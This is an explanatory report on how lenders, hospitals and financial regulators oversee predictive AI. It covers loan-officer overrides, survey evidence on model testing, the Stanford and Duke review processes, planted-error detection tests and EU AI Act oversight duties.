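Loan officers are likely to write more about loans that deserve a closer look, so their notes are not random. *Second Opinions*, a study of the US online lender LendingClub, is less exposed to this problem because LendingClub randomly selected some borrowers for verification. A person reviewed those borrowers' cases, while the algorithm's price stood for the rest. The researchers compared borrowers whose recorded credit profiles were identical.

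Borrowers whom a person had reviewed paid significantly higher interest rates. The size of the reviewers' adjustments also helped to predict later defaults, beyond what the AI had predicted. The researchers argue that this was because the reviewers had recognised hidden risk, not because higher rates made the loans harder to repay. They attribute this recognition to people weighing the same information differently from the algorithm.

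If the researchers are right, human reviewers can improve a credit model even without private knowledge of the borrower. The savings-bank advisers in Germany did not manage this. But the researchers also suggest that reviewers may have raised rates out of caution, because they were unsure about the AI or wanted to protect their own interests. In that case, some creditworthy borrowers would have paid more only because they were randomly selected for a check.

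The Chinese officers lowered the AI's rates, while the LendingClub reviewers raised them. The Chinese lender was competing for customers and, for the first half of the year, did not explicitly judge its officers on the quality of their loans. A reviewer whose task is to verify a borrower has more reason to look for problems. A lender should therefore expect its reviewers to override the AI in whichever direction their job rewards, and should check whether the loans they changed performed better as a result.

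### Clinicians' role after launch

Hospitals can learn from overrides in the same way, but only if someone collects them. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, without naming the review's authors. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

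The review does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live. A paper about building an AI system may leave out the committee that later oversees it. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample and reported everything that was done, about a fifth of all deployments could have such a mechanism without any appearing in the sample. The doctors who used these systems presumably still checked individual outputs, but the studies did not describe any way for those checks to lead to changes in the system.

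*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a paper on how health systems govern clinical AI, explains how a hospital can lack that route. Responsibility for monitoring spreads across several departments, and clinicians' comments may not reach anyone with the authority to change the software. The threshold for a sepsis alarm could then stay the same even if every doctor on a ward knew the alarm was unreliable.

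## Surveys of how well organisations understand and check their AI

Twelve studies of clinical deployments are too few to show how common such gaps are. Survey researchers have asked thousands of hospitals and hundreds of financial firms the same questions, and can compare organisations that know a lot about AI with those that know little. The main weakness of this evidence is that the organisations report on themselves.

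### How many US hospitals test their models

In its 2023 and 2024 surveys on information technology, the American Hospital Association asked US hospitals whether they used predictive models, such as software that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis or a fall. It also asked what share of those models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

In a *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues analysed 2023 survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the university. Of those that did, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive and Tradeoffs (2025) reported.

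Those two figures probably count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models. A US government brief based on the same survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), counted these hospitals separately from those that had tested only some or a few.

| Hospitals using predictive AI that had | 2023 | 2024 |
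|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The 44% figure therefore does not mean that most hospitals never test for bias. But the looser count overstates how much hospitals test, since it includes a hospital that has tested its model that predicts missed appointments but not its sepsis alarm.

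Many respondents didn't know what their hospital had tested. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 18% about monitoring and 21% about bias. If these percentages share a total with the figures in the table, as seems likely, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. The survey was meant to be answered by the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. Someone else at the hospital may have known about a test, but the hospital would find it hard to act on a result that its chief information officer didn't know about.

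The questions also don't cover generative AI. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that 31.5% of hospitals already used it within their patient records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. So the testing figures don't show how many hospitals check LLM-drafted notes.

### Which hospitals test the most

Hospitals were more likely to report local testing if they had built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The table below gives the government brief's 2024 figures for several kinds of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and show those that had checked all or most of their models.

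| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
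| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Rates of accuracy testing differ much more between hospitals that belong to a system and independent hospitals (35 percentage points) than between hospitals of different sizes (9 points). The first gap was only 22 points in 2023, and it grew mostly because system members tested more. The rate among independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, which could be chance, because fewer than 200 of the independent hospitals in the sample used predictive AI.

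Independent hospitals test their AI less than system members do, but they also use less of it, so they are not necessarily the bigger danger to patients. About 22% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI but did not report accuracy tests on most of it (59% of the 37% that use it). The figure for system members is about 21% (24% of the 86% that use it), and they far outnumber independent hospitals.

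The wording of the question also favours hospitals that belong to a health system. Because it accepts tests on data from the hospital's "health system", a small rural hospital can count a test that head office ran on patients at a city hospital 100 miles away. That test would not show whether the model works for the rural hospital's own patients.

In each year, for-profit hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024). A few large chains probably set one policy and gave one answer for all their hospitals, since so many hospitals deciding separately seem unlikely to have produced matching rates twice. If so, the for-profit figures reflect the policies of a handful of head offices, and one chain changing its policy could shift them by many percentage points.

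The link between building a model and testing it also exists partly because development requires testing. A hospital that develops its own sepsis model has to try it on its own patients to find out whether it works, whereas a hospital that buys one can switch it on the same day. Hospitals that build models also differ from the rest to begin with. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 55% of those in a health system had developed some of it themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals.

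The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong and her colleagues suggested why a hospital might skip testing: the cost, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive, a belief that nobody requires it, and underestimating the harm a model could do. Better knowledge would help with the last two and perhaps with technical capacity, but it would do little for a hospital that knows its model needs testing and can't afford a statistician.

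In 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, and 74% held more than one person or group accountable. In their brief, Chang and colleagues did not report whether hospitals with a committee tested more of their models than the rest. That comparison would have been closer to organisational AI literacy than those they made.

### What UK financial firms understand

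The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers, surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of those using AI or planning to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they had "complete understanding". Firms mostly attributed the gaps to systems they had bought from other companies.

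Tom Mutton of the Bank later told a committee of the UK Parliament that only 34% of management felt they fully understood their models. That goes slightly beyond the survey, which asked about the firm's understanding, not its managers'. A firm could answer "complete" because its data scientists understand the model, even if nobody on the board does.

Self-ratings like these are a poor way to rank firms by how much they know. A bank whose validators have spent months finding odd behaviour in a neural network has good reason to report only partial understanding, and may therefore rate itself below a bank that has never looked. Having tools for explaining models isn't a reliable sign of complete understanding either, since 81% of the firms using AI had at least one such method, far more than claimed complete understanding.

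Those firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. About a quarter of that 55% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions alone but people were supposed to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

#### The 2026 survey

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. 196 firms took part, and 105 of them answered the full set of questions. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the firms and the questions both changed, so comparing the two editions can't show whether understanding has improved.

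The new edition shows that UK firms understand the AI systems they buy less well than those they build, and that bought systems are a growing share of their most important AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for their own systems, but only 24% did so for other companies' systems. Bought systems made up 39% of all the AI systems in the survey. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning important to the business or its customers, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

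The Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contracts for highly material external systems. A contract may help a bank recover money after a failure, but it won't help a loan officer spot a wrong score. The original Epic sepsis model illustrates the risk of relying on a vendor's figures, because Epic reported much higher accuracy than the Michigan researchers found. Firms can't always run their own tests, though, and 34% of respondents said that limited transparency held back their use of external systems.

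The survey also asked about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, and that only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. The 2% is reassuring, but 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules. As with the bank's fraud rules, a person may not have approved each action. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for the sensitive work of making trades, payments or decisions about customers.

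### From policy to practice

In the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Lewis Silkin notes that firms had stronger controls before launch than afterwards. The pattern was similar but weaker among US hospitals, of which 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 58% had evaluated or monitored all or most of them after launch.

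This is the wrong order for catching many important errors, because a credit model that passes every test before launch can still drift afterwards. Organisations that say they monitor their AI also may not read the results. Knight Capital, for example, could have truthfully said that its systems sent staff warnings about errors, although staff did not act on them.

IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports an even wider gap in a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. It found that 26% of the banks had no dedicated policy on AI model risk, so presumably about three-quarters had one, but only 18% had fully working governance processes. The survey also found that 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed set limits, and 92% had at least one LLM that staff had developed or were running outside the bank's formal governance.

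SAS, which produced this research with Microsoft and FT Longitude, sells software for managing model risk, so it has an interest in finding that banks need help. Some of the standards are also demanding. Only 19% of banks monitored their models for drift in real time, but a bank can't learn in real time whether its mortgage customers will default, and a careful monthly check might work just as well. The figure for ungoverned LLMs is harder to dismiss, because a bank can't test or monitor a system that its risk managers don't know about.

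Of the same respondents, 63% were willing to use a "black-box" model, whose reasoning nobody can follow, if it performed better than a model they could explain. This can be reasonable. The car lender's equation, for example, would have been worth using even if nobody had understood it, provided that someone had measured its results as carefully as the researchers did. But a bank that does without explanations depends entirely on monitoring, and monitoring is where banks were weakest in the surveys.

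The FCA's supervisors offer a partial check on what firms say about themselves. In October 2026 they reported that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging or approving uses of AI, according to the National Law Review. Some had assumed, without testing, that customers would understand the AI's output. The FCA also asked firms to keep human oversight meaningful and not treat it as box-ticking. Its findings confirm that the gap exists, but it did not say how many firms fell short.

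### Skills and oversight around the world

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell them AI and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. About two-thirds of the financial firms were not monitoring their AI for bias, and half had adopted methods for explaining its decisions.

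The vendors gave a lower assessment, judging that more than half of their clients had little or no expertise in using explanation tools. This is one of the few estimates of firms' knowledge that doesn't come from the firms themselves. Vendors can compare many clients, but those that sell training or support may be inclined to conclude that their clients need it.

More than half of firms (55%) considered loss of human oversight a top risk. The share was 60% among traditional institutions and 42% among regulators. Regulators were more likely than firms to hold the financial firm mainly responsible for an AI's mistakes (38% against 18%). A bank that expects its vendor to share the blame has less reason to learn how the vendor's model fails. Among regulators, 48% named a lack of AI training as an obstacle to using AI themselves.

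The survey includes something close to a measure of organisational AI literacy, since firms rated how well prepared their workforce was for AI. Better-prepared firms were more likely to report that AI had raised their profits, but a firm can gain financially from AI without overseeing it better. Cigna's staff, for example, were well prepared to use PxDx, and it saved the company money without improving oversight.

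The results of these surveys also depend on who answers them. The Cambridge researchers warn that firms interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, and 37% of their financial firms had 50 employees or fewer. In the UK regulators' survey, by contrast, ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of financial and property firms had adopted AI, compared with 75% of the firms in the regulators' 2024 survey. Some of that difference arises because the official survey included property firms, but the regulators probably also heard from larger firms, which adopt AI more often. The hospital survey is the most representative of these, with a 51% response rate in 2024 and statistical weights to correct for the kinds of hospital that didn't reply. The weights can't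 correct for hospitals that didn't reply because their answers would have been poor.

### Why expertise and testing go together

Organisations with more AI expertise seem to check their AI more. Hospitals that build models test more of them, and UK firms better understand the systems they built. This pattern doesn't show that hiring AI experts would lead a hospital to start testing its models, because it could appear even if the experts made no difference.

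Suppose there are 100 rich hospitals and 100 poor ones. Rich hospitals test their models 80% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time, whether or not they employ AI experts. But 80 of the rich hospitals have experts, and only 20 of the poor ones do.

| | Hospitals with AI experts | Hospitals without AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 64 of 80 test | 16 of 20 test |
| Poor | 8 of 20 test | 32 of 80 test |
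| All | 72 of 100 test | 48 of 100 test |

Within each row except the bottom one, hospitals with and without experts are equally likely to test. In the bottom row, hospitals with experts are 24 points more likely to test because money is a confounder, a factor that leads hospitals both to hire experts and to run tests.

The table compares hospitals of similar wealth, but real hospitals differ in several ways at once. Hospitals that belong to a system have more money, more patients to test on and more in-house developers, and they more often use the same records vendor. The government brief compares hospitals on one characteristic at a time, so it can't separate these influences. The vendor alone could explain some of the pattern. If the market leader supplied a testing tool with its models, its customers would report more testing without knowing more about AI.

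Testing can also produce knowledge. Michigan's researchers became experts on the faults of the Epic sepsis model by testing it. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether a hospital's expertise or its testing came first. Experts may also raise the reported rate of testing without any extra tests, because a hospital that employs them is less likely to answer "don't know".

Even if expertise leads to more testing, more testing need not lead to fewer wrong decisions. A hospital could have tested the care-management algorithm for accuracy, found that it predicted costs well and continued to overlook sick Black patients. Michigan knew that its sepsis model was weak and used it for years afterwards. Both hospitals could truthfully have reported in the survey that they had tested for accuracy. The survey's questions on predictive AI don't cover wrong decisions that reached patients,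 and neither do the main results of the financial surveys, so there is no way to check whether organisations that test more make fewer wrong decisions.

Two extra questions would make the hospital survey much more informative. It could ask for the date and result of the last test of the hospital's riskiest model, which is harder to exaggerate than a general "yes". It could also ask whether any test in the past year led the hospital to change a model's threshold, restrict its use or switch it off. A hospital with good models might honestly answer no. But if hospitals with experts tested more and hardly ever changed anything, this would suggest that the experts' knowledge wasn't reaching the people who run the systems.

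## Controls that hospitals and banks have built

A hospital that finds a fault in its AI can raise an alert threshold, limit where staff use the system, change how they check it, or switch it off. Staff at two US hospital groups, Stanford and Duke, have published accounts of how they make these decisions, and regulators have collected accounts from banks. Most of the accounts come from the people who run the controls, and they cover procedures far more than errors prevented.

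### One tool's route through Stanford

Stanford Health Care requires a formal review of every proposed use of AI, according to *Our Process*, a page by HEAL-AI, the Stanford lab that handles the ethical part of the review. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six reviews. FURM stands for "fair, useful and reliable AI models".

One of the six tools estimates a patient's risk of peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, so that the hospital can refer likely cases to its vascular clinic. In the first stage, the reviewers mapped each decision the score would affect. They also simulated the workflow, allowing for how many patients staff could handle, because a correct warning doesn't help if the clinic has no appointments. Other reviewers projected the costs and interviewed people about ethical problems.

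The reviewers expected the tool to affect about 1,400 patients a year and to need no outside funding. They also found that most of the patients who would get a score were white, although one aim was to miss fewer cases among patients who were not white or not male. The hospital's leaders approved the tool for implementation.

The second stage of a review covers testing on the hospital's own data and identifies the people responsible for the tool's clinical use, budget and software. The third stage covers plans for a "silent" deployment, in which the scores are hidden from staff. A "loud" deployment follows, in which staff act on the scores, sometimes for a randomly chosen group of patients. The plan also sets how often to check the tool and may set a performance level below which the hospital retrains it. The 2024 account ends while the arterial tool is still being implemented, so it includes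 no monitoring results or decision to withdraw the tool.

A silent deployment can reveal a broken data feed or differences between current patients and those in the earlier tests. Most of Stanford's questions for this phase are about whether the tool's inputs and outputs match those on old records, so a hospital using them could miss that a tool predicts the wrong thing. If a hospital had first tested the original Epic sepsis model against billing codes, a silent run might have just reproduced the inflated result.

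Interviews may be better at finding this kind of fault. One proposed tool predicted which cancer patients would make unplanned emergency visits. The reviewers noticed that its training data came from patients who had gone to the emergency department, so it might direct help towards people who readily seek care. The care-management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs had a similar fault, which researchers found only after the algorithm was in wide use.

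Stanford held the cancer tool back for a different reason. It needed full-time nurses to help a fairly small group of patients. Cost relative to benefit counted against at least three of the four tools that did not advance. These refusals are therefore weak evidence that the process catches inaccurate AI.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework now in use at Stanford for monitoring AI tools after launch. It checks whether a system is running properly, whether it is still accurate and whether it still benefits patients or staff. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure and when to review it. It also specifies who must act and what they must do, which Knight Capital's error emails did not.

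### Stop points and retirements

Duke Health has an oversight committee that keeps an inventory of its AI systems, so that none goes untested, and evaluates them at set checkpoints. In *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported that Duke was managing 52 models this way. The review *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* likens the checkpoints to regulatory stop points. One of the four phases in Duke's process is a silent evaluation like Stanford's, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*.

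Published accounts of withdrawals are harder to interpret. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, another large health system's account of its own programme, lists ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. The paper uses "retirement" to mean removing a tool the hospital no longer needs, and distinguishes this from removing one for errors or poor performance. The two retirements therefore show that the health system can switch a tool off, but not that monitoring has ever led it to do so.

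Some monitoring also measures the wrong thing. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial of AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. The trial covered 8,527 patient encounters and tracked documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A hospital that tracked only those measures could see burnout fall without knowing how many errors its doctors had signed off. The same paper describes a system that combines experiments, clinician feedback and technical monitoring, and notes that such working examples remain rare despite dozens of published frameworks.

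### Tests and toolkits in finance

The bank that postponed its machine-learning trading model had an older, non-AI model to compare it with. According to the Financial Stability Board, the new model fell short on stability and overall performance, and its complexity made it harder to assess. The Board prefers firms to set pass marks before they see the results, which makes it harder for a team to talk itself into accepting a model it has spent months building. It also says that a system's designers should not be the ones who monitor it after launch.

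The case study leaves out the bank's name and the test results, so outsiders can't judge whether the bank was right to postpone. The bank also had its own money at stake, unlike an insurer whose system wrongly denies claims.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has tried to spread such practices by having firms write them down. In March 2026 it published a toolkit developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms through Project MindForge, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit's handbook covers older kinds of AI as well as generative AI and agents. MLex's *Singapore rolls out AI risk management toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) lists its four areas as governance, risk assessment, controls over a system's life and "enablers".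 DBS, a large Singaporean bank, is among the firms that supplied examples, according to Yeo's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* (2026).

MindForge grew out of earlier efforts to make general advice usable. MAS issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, and an industry group turned them into a methodology between 2020 and 2023, according to Linklaters, a law firm. Case studies from volunteers can help a smaller bank copy a control, but they are poor evidence that the control works, because firms are unlikely to volunteer their failures.

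### Who gets a human decision on a loan

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how German lenders arrange human review of consumer loans of up to about €1 million. It draws on a roundtable and interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders. In the process it describes, software marks each application green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff should reject red applications and generally approve green ones. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who can consider other criteria and decide largely independently of the software.

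Like any selective review, this depends on the software correctly flagging uncertain cases. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as an applicant with no income. It could have shown red with high confidence, and then no analyst would have looked at the file.

The lenders also let staff bypass the software when an applicant's circumstances don't fit its data fields, as one bank did for parents on leave who wanted a home loan. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling". This is consistent with the lending experiments, in which people helped most when they had information the model lacked. However, someone has to talk to the applicant, because an online form without a free-text box wouldn't capture the severance pay.

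Staff can also use their discretion badly. The same adviser had heard colleagues refuse a creditworthy customer because another borrower in the same industry had once defaulted. Züger and colleagues did not compare the lenders' decisions with later repayments, so it is unclear whether the special cases improve lending overall.

The interviews also revealed a gap in AI literacy. Some staff who used the software every day called it AI, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. An officer who overestimates the system may assume that it has already taken the severance pay into account. Züger and colleagues suggest providing training and appointing someone to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved. They add that staff may be less willing to override the software's recommendation if they fear punishment for getting it wrong.

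### Measuring detection with planted errors

A lender can test how many AI errors its officers catch by adding files with recommendations it knows are wrong to the normal queue. It tells officers that some files are tests, but not which ones, and counts how many they correct. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The number of planted errors, n, depends on the expected detection rate, d, and the margin of error the lender will accept, m. At 95% confidence,

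n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m².

If the lender expects a detection rate near 60% and wants to measure it to within 10 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01, or about 92 planted errors. If the officers catch 55 of them, the lender can estimate that they catch between 50% and 70% of errors like these. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 369 planted errors.

The test would show if the detection rate had halved since the previous year, but a fall from 60% to 50% could be chance. It also measures only the team as a whole. Each of twenty officers would see fewer than five planted errors, and judging every officer to the same precision would take 1,840 in total.

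If the AI is wrong on 5% of applications, adding 92 errors to 5,000 applications raises the share of errors to 6.7%. Adding them to 1,000 raises it to 13%, which could make officers more alert than usual. The lender should therefore spread the test over several months.

The choice of which errors to plant matters more than the arithmetic. A lender can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but it knows only about the ones someone found, which were probably easier to catch. A random audit of old files would turn up some that were missed. Planted files also need fictional applicants, or a safeguard that removes the file before anyone lends money on it. In a hospital, a planted error that reached a real patient's treatment could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

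Officers who know about the tests might become too suspicious of the AI, so the lender should also measure false overrides. If it expects a rate of about 4% and wants to estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points, it needs around 369 files on which the AI is known to be right. Senior staff could recheck ordinary files to confirm that the AI was right.

### Why an override rate is not enough

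Override rates are much easier to collect, because the software can log every change. Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software, reports that Stanford tracks how often doctors accept or override a tool's predictions of low-value lab tests. The Financial Stability Board recommends looking for reviewers who approve everything or override in ways that suggest a deeper fault.

An override rate includes both good and bad overrides, and it depends on how often the AI is wrong. Three lenders could each review 1,000 applications and override 20 of them with very different results, even if every justified override led to the right answer.

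| | Careful review | Rubber-stamping | Arbitrary overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong outputs | 20 | 150 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Correct outputs wrongly replaced | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors after review | 8 | 138 | 40 |

The first lender's officers catch 80% of the errors and the second's catch 11%, but the two lenders' override logs look the same. A manager who responded by setting a minimum override rate would probably increase the numbers in the third column.

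*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data from an AI system's normal operation can support claims about how well it works. A lender can learn more from the log by combining it with other information. If the lender assigns files at random and one officer overrides the AI on 1% of them while another does so on 8%, at least one officer is probably misjudging when to override. Planted errors would help show which, as would later repayments, although there are no repayments to check for applicants who were refused.

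Logs of review time can sometimes settle the matter alone, as with Cigna's 1.2-second denials.

### Which controls have measured results

Few of these controls have been through a test that counted wrong decisions with and without them.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Staff use AI that nobody has tested | In use at Duke, without a measured effect on errors |
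| Local or silent testing | A model works elsewhere but not here | Exposed the weak sepsis model at Michigan |
| Thresholds for human review | Reviewers spend their attention on routine cases | Cut radiologists' workload by 44% in the MASAI trial without meaningfully more missed cancers; unmeasured at the German lenders |
| Protected review time | Reviewers sign without reading | A recommendation; Chinese loan officers did worse at the busiest hours |
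| Authority to stop a system | A fault continues while staff look for someone to decide | A recommendation |
| Tracking of overrides | The same error keeps coming back | Loan records show which overrides lost money, but not that tracking reduces them |
| Planted errors | Reviewers' attention fades unnoticed | Experiments measure detection this way; the benefit in daily work is unproven |
| Practice without AI | Skills fade | A recommendation that some hospitals have begun to follow |

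To protect time for checks, an organisation has to limit workload as well as set a rule. If a proper check takes eight minutes, an officer with 100 files to clear in a day can't give every file one, however strongly the policy encourages care. Rewarding officers for the quality of their checks, as the Board suggests, would have little effect under such a quota.

Similarly, the authority to stop a system is of little use without a plan for what happens next. A bank whose software decides 2,000 card applications a day may have only enough staff to handle 200. Its managers will hesitate to stop the software unless they can fall back on an older model or let the backlog grow. The Financial Stability Board therefore includes partial measures, such as handing decisions over to people in stages or restricting the AI to lower-risk work until the concern passes.

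Regular sessions without AI keep doctors' skills fresh and also show how well they perform alone. A hospital needs to know this to tell whether its AI is helping them.

### Cost, vendors and fast agents

Many hospitals could not copy Stanford. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to build a single AI model into a hospital's workflow. Their own team had enough staff to complete about one stage of a review a month. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends that a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist share responsibility for each model, but it accepts that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

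Some of the controls need far fewer resources. At two minutes a file, reviewing 92 planted errors would take loan officers about three hours in total, plus the work of preparing the errors. A small bank could manage that even if it couldn't employ a data science team.

Small organisations also tend to buy their AI. Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, says that buying tools is appealing because building them is expensive, but that bought tools bring new weaknesses in oversight. Vendors often don't make up for these weaknesses. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after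 launch.

A buyer can still test a tool that it can't inspect. A hospital, for example, could keep a set of its own past cases with confirmed answers and run them through the tool whenever the vendor changes it. The hospital would need the vendor to announce updates and allow these tests, and should get agreement on both before signing the contract. Having too few cases is a harder problem. With 40 sepsis cases a year, even a hospital with expert staff can measure the share its model catches only to within about 15 percentage points. Similar hospitals would have to pool their results to get a more precise figure.

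The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for banks, raised a different objection in its response to the Board's consultation (GFMA (2026)). It warned against turning sound practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. Banks have an interest in flexible rules, but the warning is reasonable for untested controls. A compulsory override target, for example, could make lending worse.

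AI agents would overwhelm even a well-funded team of reviewers. If an agent handled 500 tasks a day in 200 steps each, spending ten seconds checking each step would take about 35 full-time reviewers. The Board instead suggests limiting what the agent can do. A bank can ban some actions, require two people to authorise payments above a set value and keep the agent away from payment systems. A spending limit works however fast the agent acts, provided the agent can't get around it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

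*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the general capabilities an LLM uses for many tasks across an organisation. A hospital could, for instance, check how well its LLM summarises records without setting up separate monitoring for discharge letters, referrals and insurance forms. This would save work, but a model that summarises most records well might still fail on one ward's unusual abbreviations.

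Software can also monitor clinical AI. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a monitor for AI that detects bleeding in the brain. The monitor warns clinicians when confidence in a result is low. Like the traffic light in the Pakistani trial, it could miss an error if it makes the same mistake as the AI. Hospitals can test for this with planted errors too, and a monitor can check thousands of them in the time a radiologist needs for a few.

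## What laws and supervisors require

Stanford and Duke chose most of their controls themselves, and other hospitals are largely free to do less. Lawmakers and supervisors can limit that freedom by requiring a person to take part in a decision, that person to be competent, or evidence that the person's checks catch errors. An inspector can confirm from a staff rota that somebody takes part and roughly judge competence from training records. To find out whether the checks work, the inspector would need figures such as a detection rate, which hardly any rules require.

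### Which health and credit uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their purpose. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that need a safety certificate from an outside body. Much medical-imaging software needs such a certificate.

| Use of AI | High-risk? | Duties start |
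|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person who applies for credit | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Finding bleeds on CT scans | Yes, if the software needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| Drafting a credit proposal for a company | Probably not, since the list covers the creditworthiness of people | – |
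| Detecting financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category | – |
| Deciding claims at a private health insurer | Not on the list by name | – |

The duties for uses on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certified products a year later. Lawmakers postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law was published on 24 July and came into force three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported. Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years.

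The list leaves out some uses that have caused trouble elsewhere. A European insurer with software like Cigna's PxDx could argue that the software falls outside the list because it neither sets prices nor assesses risk. The regional bank's assistant for business loans would probably fall outside too, except perhaps when the borrower is a sole trader. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, advises firms to write down why they consider a system high-risk or not, and gives routing insurance claims as an example that needs real analysis.

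### What Articles 14 and 26 ask of providers and deployers

Article 14 deals with how providers build high-risk systems. People must be able to oversee a system "effectively" while it is in use, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must enable the deployer's staff, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
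- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

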